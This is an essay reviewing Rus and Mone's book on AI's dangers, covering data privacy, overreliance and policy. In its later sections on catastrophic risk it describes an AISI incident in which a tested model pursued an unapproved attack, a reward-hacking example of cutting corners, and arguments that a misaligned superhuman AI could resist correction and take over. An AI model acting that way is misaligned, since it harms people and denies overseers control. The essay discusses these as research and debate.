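The last step uses the same rule that trains an ordinary neural network, but adjusts the data instead of the weights. After many rounds, the artificial images often look like noise to a person, yet a network can learn from them about as well as from the originals. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, cite a case in which 10,000 artificial images trained a network to 85.5% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for all 50,000 real images.

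The hope is that a hospital, for example, could share the artificial data instead of its patients' scans. One way to test this is a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the original data. If that data came from patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

Early results looked good. In *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (2022), attackers scored about 0.99 against a network trained on real pictures of clothing, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Against networks trained on distilled pictures, they scored between 0.50 and 0.53. But attackers did no better against a network trained on a small subset of the real pictures, so much of the protection may have come from using less data. The networks trained on distilled pictures were more accurate, at about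 87% compared with 81% for the subset.

Later studies are less favourable. *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested several methods and concluded that distillation cannot help to prevent membership inference. It also found that distillation made networks' accuracy more uneven across classes of image. If the same happened with data about people, a remedy for the security problems on Rus and Mone's list would worsen bias, which is also on the list. Chen and colleagues show that the artificial data from current methods carry traces of the training process, which an attacker can use to identify members of the original data and recover sensitive samples.

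Current evidence suggests that dataset distillation saves computing time but does not reliably keep training data private. Even if it did, a hacker could still try to steal the finished model or trick it into a wrong answer.

### Overreliance and other social harms

Rus takes most of her examples of overreliance from daily life. In the published excerpt, Rus and Mone describe a taxi ride during a public celebration that had closed several streets. The driver's navigation app did not account for the barriers and kept recommending a blocked road, and the driver kept following its directions. After they circled the same area three times, Rus suggested looking up and taking the longer way round.

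Rus worries most about young people. Teenagers could feel worse about how they look when friends alter their photographs with AI, and an online "friend" could turn out to be a program. She also fears that people who depend on AI for knowledge will fail to develop their ability to learn. She considers overreliance a less serious concern than ethics or bias, and she concedes that most people lost their mental arithmetic to calculators without this holding back the species. But she thinks people should still be able to write essays, do sums and find their way around a city unaided.

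Rus supports her argument for carrying knowledge in one's head with the story of her run with Grosu. They could connect self-driving cars with a worm's brain without looking anything up, because they already knew about both subjects. This is only one anecdote, but it's a fair example, since Grosu had spent years studying what AI could learn from nature and a quick search in the park would not have replaced that.

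A recent experiment supports the idea that knowledge protects people from bad advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes the study, which was led by Orson Xu and published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers showed images of skin conditions to members of the public and to primary care clinicians, with and without an AI system's diagnosis. Some participants also saw an explanation of the diagnosis, such as a heat map of the important parts of the image or a few sentences from a large language model.

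The AI generally made both non-experts and clinicians more accurate. But the non-experts improved largely because they deferred to it, and they trusted the language model's explanations whether right or wrong. Vague explanations convinced them more than specific ones. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, who did best when they saw the diagnosis without an explanation.

This result complicates the usual remedy for opacity, which is to have the system explain itself. An explanation helps only if the reader can judge it, and the people who most need help often can't. For example, a patient who reads a fluent paragraph about a mole is mostly judging the writing, whereas an engineer who inspects 19 neurons is checking how the system works.

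The study compared people with different training and did not follow anyone over years of using AI, so it does not test Rus's larger fear that people will lose skills they now have. Her taxi driver is a different case, since anyone could see the barriers. The habit of checking the app against the street would have helped him more than knowledge.

### What the book asks of government

The book proposes legal remedies for problems with privacy, intellectual property and misinformation, which are harder for engineers to fix. According to Publishers Weekly, Rus and Mone want federal oversight of AI development and want companies to tell consumers when content is AI-generated. The NetGalley reviewer says the book also links to a set of MIT policy briefs.

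The *AI Policy Briefs* from MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing consist of a general framework for the United States and shorter papers on language models, AI that supports workers, labels for AI-generated content, and schools. Rus is not on the committee responsible for them, so they may not match her views in detail.

MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI* explains the framework, which starts from existing agencies and laws. Impersonating a doctor is illegal, for example, so having an AI system pose as one and prescribe medicine should be too. Companies would state the purpose of each AI tool in advance to make clear which regulator is responsible for it. They would also have to build in guardrails against misuse. A user who ignored an obvious danger could bear the blame, which the committee compares to sticking a fork in a toaster.

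The framework also calls for public standards for auditing AI tools and recommends that the government consider a new self-regulatory body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Some AI abilities, such as mass surveillance, go beyond what people could do before and may need their own laws.

This approach works best for tools with a definite use, such as a program that diagnoses skin disease. It is less suited to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose to declare and no obvious regulator. The committee recognises this problem, and would hold the company that offers a specific service primarily responsible, with the maker of the underlying model sharing responsibility if the model fails to perform as promised. That rule would help a customer with a faulty product, but it would be less useful when someone plans a fraud or a weapon with a model that performs as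 promised.

Disclosure has a similar gap, because a person who makes a deepfake to deceive will not label it. It could still do some good among legitimate businesses. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, people rated a chatbot's reply as less empathetic when they knew that a chatbot had written it. A company whose customers react that way has a reason not to disclose that it uses a chatbot unless the law requires it. As of early December 2026, neither disclosure nor oversight of the kind Rus and Mone propose appears to be general federal law.

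## Catastrophic risk in the book, and what reviewers made of it

Some AI researchers fear that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Unlike fraud, biased software or even waves of layoffs, these harms would allow no recovery. Misuse could cause them, for example if a terrorist group made a weapon with AI's help. So could an AI system that pursues aims its makers never intended and cannot correct.

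Rus and Mone mention catastrophic misuse, as Solventum's reviewer found weapons of mass destruction among the threats in the book. It is harder to tell how much they say about loss of control. In an excerpt published by Fast Company Middle East, Rus notes that some experts think AI "may threaten our dominance as a species". She adds that people naturally fear anything that could be as smart as they are, then suggests that much of the public's fear is economic and spends the rest of the excerpt on work. The excerpt comes from a chapter on jobs, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the book. No chapter title in the library catalogue record mentions extinction or loss of control. A NetGalley reviewer lists "controls" among the book's societal topics, but the word may only mean regulation.

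Rus's articles, talks and interviews, from before and after the book, give a fuller picture of her own view.

### Why Rus doubts an AI apocalypse

In *Rise of the robots*, an article for the *Financial Times*, Rus (2018) called fears of an AI apocalypse "hugely inflated" because AI was too limited. She wrote that it came nowhere near people in perception, reasoning, communication or creativity, had no social intelligence and couldn't make unfamiliar combinations of ideas. She expected these limits to keep it from "out-thinking humanity".

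Rus gives a longer version in *Remarks about AI*, an undated talk that shares several passages with the article. She separates narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, which would match or exceed people across a broad range of mental tasks. Her example of narrow AI is AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. It could analyze every recorded game, but it could not play on a larger board or play chess or Go Fish. She said that general AI was the kind everyone feared, that nobody knew how to get there from narrow AI, and that most experts thought it was decades away.

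This argument was reasonable at the time, but it holds only as long as the limits do. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 could hardly have come from familiar combinations of ideas. In *The Heart and the Chip*, Rus and Mone still called general AI "a distant possibility", on the grounds that a program that plays chess like a grandmaster couldn't steer a car or find a coffee cup. That is true of a chess program, but it was already a poor description of the language models of 2024, which could at least attempt almost any task involving text.

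Rus has since changed the argument somewhat. In a 2026 interview, NOVA's *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, she said that today's large models rest on statistics and contain no representation of physics or the real world, and that this limits what they can achieve. She also thought that making them bigger was improving them less than it had a year or two earlier. She described a humanoid robot that correctly watered a plant at her request. When she then asked it to water her friend, it reached for the can, ready to pour water on the friend's shoes.

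The story is good evidence that robots lack common sense, but much weaker evidence about what software can do without a body. Most accounts of how people could lose control of AI begin with software.

The 2018 article also quotes Max Tegmark, a colleague of Rus's at MIT, who likes to say that asking people whether they are for or against AI is like asking our ancestors whether they were for or against fire. Rus uses the line to support her view that AI is neither good nor bad in itself. The year before, however, Tegmark had published *Life 3.0*, a book about the catastrophic threats that AI could pose. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he explained why he and other experts wanted urgent action on AI that would outperform people at almost everything. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026)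 reports that by September 2026 he was calling for an "FDA for AI", named after the American agency that decides whether a new drug may go on sale. Someone can therefore accept the comparison with fire and still think AI's dangers call for much stricter control than Rus has proposed.

### Supervillains and human agency

Rus gave her most systematic account of AI's dangers in a talk on 10 July 2025, which appears in Digital Watch's *The State of the model* (2025). She sorted them by when they might arrive:

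- **Short term:** privacy breaches, misinformation and cyberattacks, which are already here.
- **Medium term:** effects on jobs and the erosion of expertise, which are less certain.
- **Long term:** large climate impacts and "loss of human agency".

The last item is the closest she came to discussing loss of control, and she didn't explain it. It could mean that machines take power from people, or that people gradually let machines make their decisions. The second reading fits better with her worries about overreliance.

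Rus said much more about people she calls "super villains". A single criminal with AI tools can send thousands of personalized scam messages a minute. In one case, scammers on a live call used AI-generated video to impersonate a company's chief executive, and an employee transferred millions of dollars.

Rus expressed much the same view in the 2026 interview. When the host asked whether the constant progress of robots and AI was dangerous, she replied that they are tools and "are what we choose to do with them". She again warned of supervillains, who might, for instance, use Wi-Fi to swap a car's controls so that braking turns it right. She recalled that when her group began work on self-driving cars in 2015, it first held a meeting called "Autonomous Cars: What Can Go Wrong?", with philosophers, ethicists and science fiction writers as well as engineers. In more than an hour of conversation,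 neither she nor the host raised extinction or an AI system that escapes human control.

### The tool argument

Rus's comparison of robots to hammers, her supervillains and her confidence in guardrails imply an argument that she doesn't set out in one place. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI is a tool, and a tool has no aims of its own.
2. Any harm it does therefore comes from its users or from its faults.
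3. Laws and education can restrain bad users, and engineers can guard against faults.
4. So people can manage the dangers of AI much as they manage those of other powerful tools.

The argument works well for misuse, but it doesn't guarantee that misuse will stay small, because a bad user of a tool could be a supervillain with a weapon of mass destruction.

People who fear loss of control reject the first premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, make the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) clearly explains their reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

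Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI, describing such systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers don't write a large model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from its billions of trained numbers how it will act.

Next, they argue that training a system to succeed also gives it something like wants, but only in the sense that a chess engine acts as if it wants to win. The engine defends its queen because that helps it win, not because it has feelings about the queen. Companies are now trying to build AI agents that pursue goals with less supervision, because such agents would be useful and profitable.

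Training may also produce goals that differ from the ones the developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, but left them with a craving for ice cream. Similarly, an AI system that was helpful and honest throughout its training could turn out to have strange aims once its circumstances changed.

Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a system like this that is smarter than all of humanity combined. It would have little use for people. It might think thousands of times faster than humans, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody could anticipate, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win any conflict and leave no survivors.

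None of this requires malice, so when Rus and Mone deny in *The Heart and the Chip* that robots are "evil forces to fear", they give a fair answer to science fiction but not to Yudkowsky and Soares. Rus has described part of the mechanism that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. In the NOVA interview, she explains how a car can learn to drive round a racetrack by trial and error, gaining or losing points for what it does. If the engineers gave points for speed and forgot to take any away for cutting corners, the car would probably learn to cut corners. The engineers would notice and change the scoring, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear the same kind of mistake in a system that could stop anyone from correcting it.

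There is also some evidence from practice. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an investigation into why a model it was testing had pursued an attack nobody had approved. The institute had already concluded in August that harm can arise without deliberate misuse, when agents go beyond what people have authorized them to do, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some of their safety filters off, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The attack was also far from a takeover, and the institute's own security team detected it from unusual data transfers.

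A defender of the tool argument could save the second premise by calling this a fault. But if "fault" covers an agent that attacks strangers when nobody asked it to, it also covers a superhuman system that escapes its makers, and the argument gives no reason to expect faults to stay small. Engineers usually learn to fix a tool after it has hurt someone, which works only if the harm is survivable and the tool doesn't resist repair.

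### Would there be time to brake?

Rus gives a better reply near the end of *Remarks about AI*. She says the worst case can't happen overnight, so people should agree on concrete benchmarks that would show when they need to worry. They could then "hit the brakes" before any trouble occurs. This reply doesn't depend on AI remaining weak or having no aims.

Kraus offers several points that support it. AI developers can pause training, run tests and make changes, which no one could do with evolution. They could use each generation of models to make the next one safer, and have cheap, fast models watch the more capable ones for signs of malice. Intelligence is also not the same as power, since a system that tried to take over would face billions of people and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would add more obstacles. The public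 might also become alarmed well before any takeover attempt, as AI caused job losses, scams and other visible disruption.

The AISI incident fits this picture fairly well. The harm came early, people noticed it, and the institute then changed how it runs its tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a safety test is harmless only if the system is too weak to kill everyone, and that methods that work on such systems may fail on the first one strong enough to do so. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus replies that they never explain why there should be a sharp break between the weaker systems and the first dangerous one. If AI improves in small steps, developers can test each system before moving to one that is only slightly more capable. The safeguards therefore work if progress is gradual, which is possible but not guaranteed.

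Someone also has to decide when to brake. Rus doesn't name any benchmarks in the talk. She could sensibly have started with her own list of things AI couldn't do, at least one of which it has since done. In 2018 she wrote that she didn't believe people could or should stop the advance of technology, and in July 2025 she said that stewardship is "not about slowing innovation" but about guiding it wisely. In the same talk she warned that AI was moving faster than people could build effective governance. These positions are compatible if she means that people should slow down only once a warning sign appears, but then it matters a great deal what the signs are and who has the authority to act on them.

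Her laboratory has worked on a more technical safeguard. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are Robots About to Level Up?*, Rus describes a method called barrier net, which adds a final layer to a neural network to force its output into a safe region. Nobody has to understand how the network reached its decision. The method is sensible for a car, because engineers can specify how close it may come to the edge of the road. It would be very hard to specify a safe region for an agent that writes messages and code on the open internet, where the same email could be an honest request or a fraud depending on who receives it and why.

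Kraus concludes that the case for doom depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. "Hugely inflated" may be a fair description of that number, but not of the more modest view that loss of control is possible and worth expensive precautions, because, as Kraus points out, even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

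### The reviews

The trade press reviewed the book favorably before it came out. On 4 May 2024, the anonymous reviewer for Kirkus Reviews called it an "equitable work" with something for both enthusiasts and skeptics, and praised its explanation of a technical field to general readers. The reviewer also noted that Rus and Mone "repeatedly" conclude that people are more necessary than ever.

On 29 May the reviewer for Publishers Weekly, also anonymous, called the book a "rosy assessment" and welcomed its optimism as a "refreshing corrective to AI doomsaying". The one-paragraph review names no doomsayer and no argument that the book rebuts. Its evidence for the optimism is a cancer compound, a tutoring program and the hope that AI will free workers for creative tasks. Loss of control over AI could still happen even if all of these turned out well.

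No AI safety researcher appears to have reviewed the book. Searches of LessWrong, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum, where many such researchers write, turn up no reviews.

The reviewer with the most security experience, Michael Groen, thought that Rus and Mone worry too much, if anything. Groen is a retired US Marine Corps lieutenant general who once ran the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Navigating the Perils and Promise of AI*, an undated review for The Cipher Brief, he gave the book 3.5 out of 4 "trench coats", the site's version of stars. He admired its account of partnership between people and machines and its practical advice for businesses. But he found many of the listed risks "very speculative", or likely to come under control as consumers, companies and regulators learn more. He also complained that people who discuss AI often treat everyday apps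 as if they were as dangerous as autonomous weapons or fictional killer robots.

Groen doesn't say which risks he means. His summary of the list includes deepfakes, biased data and hacking, and none of those is speculative. The employee who transferred millions to a fake chief executive, for example, is a real victim. Groen is more convincing when he expects markets and regulators to learn from common, visible harms, though they couldn't learn this way from a catastrophe that happens once.

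V. Jagannathan, who has worked in AI and computer science for four decades, wrote in his October 2024 review for Solventum that the book covers its material extremely well, but that the technology moves too fast for any book to do it justice. He wondered whether books about AI were obsolete, and suggested "living books" that readers would subscribe to and authors would keep up to date. His point applies especially to statements about what AI can't do, such as Rus's claim that AI's designs contain nothing new.

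Ordinary readers were somewhat less enthusiastic than professional reviewers. In a copy of the book's Goodreads page from March 2026, 103 ratings averaged about 3.6 out of 5. Fifty-seven readers gave the book four or five stars, and 15 gave it one or two. Several recommended it to beginners, and one called it the best of the books they had read on AI. Another was tired of "hype books with no substance". Two readers found the business examples thin, although Groen thought the business chapter was one of the book's strengths.

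The most interesting objection came from a reader named David, who wrote in November 2024 that the book largely plays down both the dangers and the benefits of AI. He thought it predicted the effects of AI in 2030 by extending the technology of 2023 linearly, ignoring the likelihood of exponential progress. He doesn't quote the passage, so it's hard to check how fair this is to the book as a whole. The objection does fit the published excerpt on jobs, where Rus expects costs to fall slowly and automation to take decades. Faster progress would bring new drugs and proofs sooner, but also leave less time to notice warning signs and act on them.
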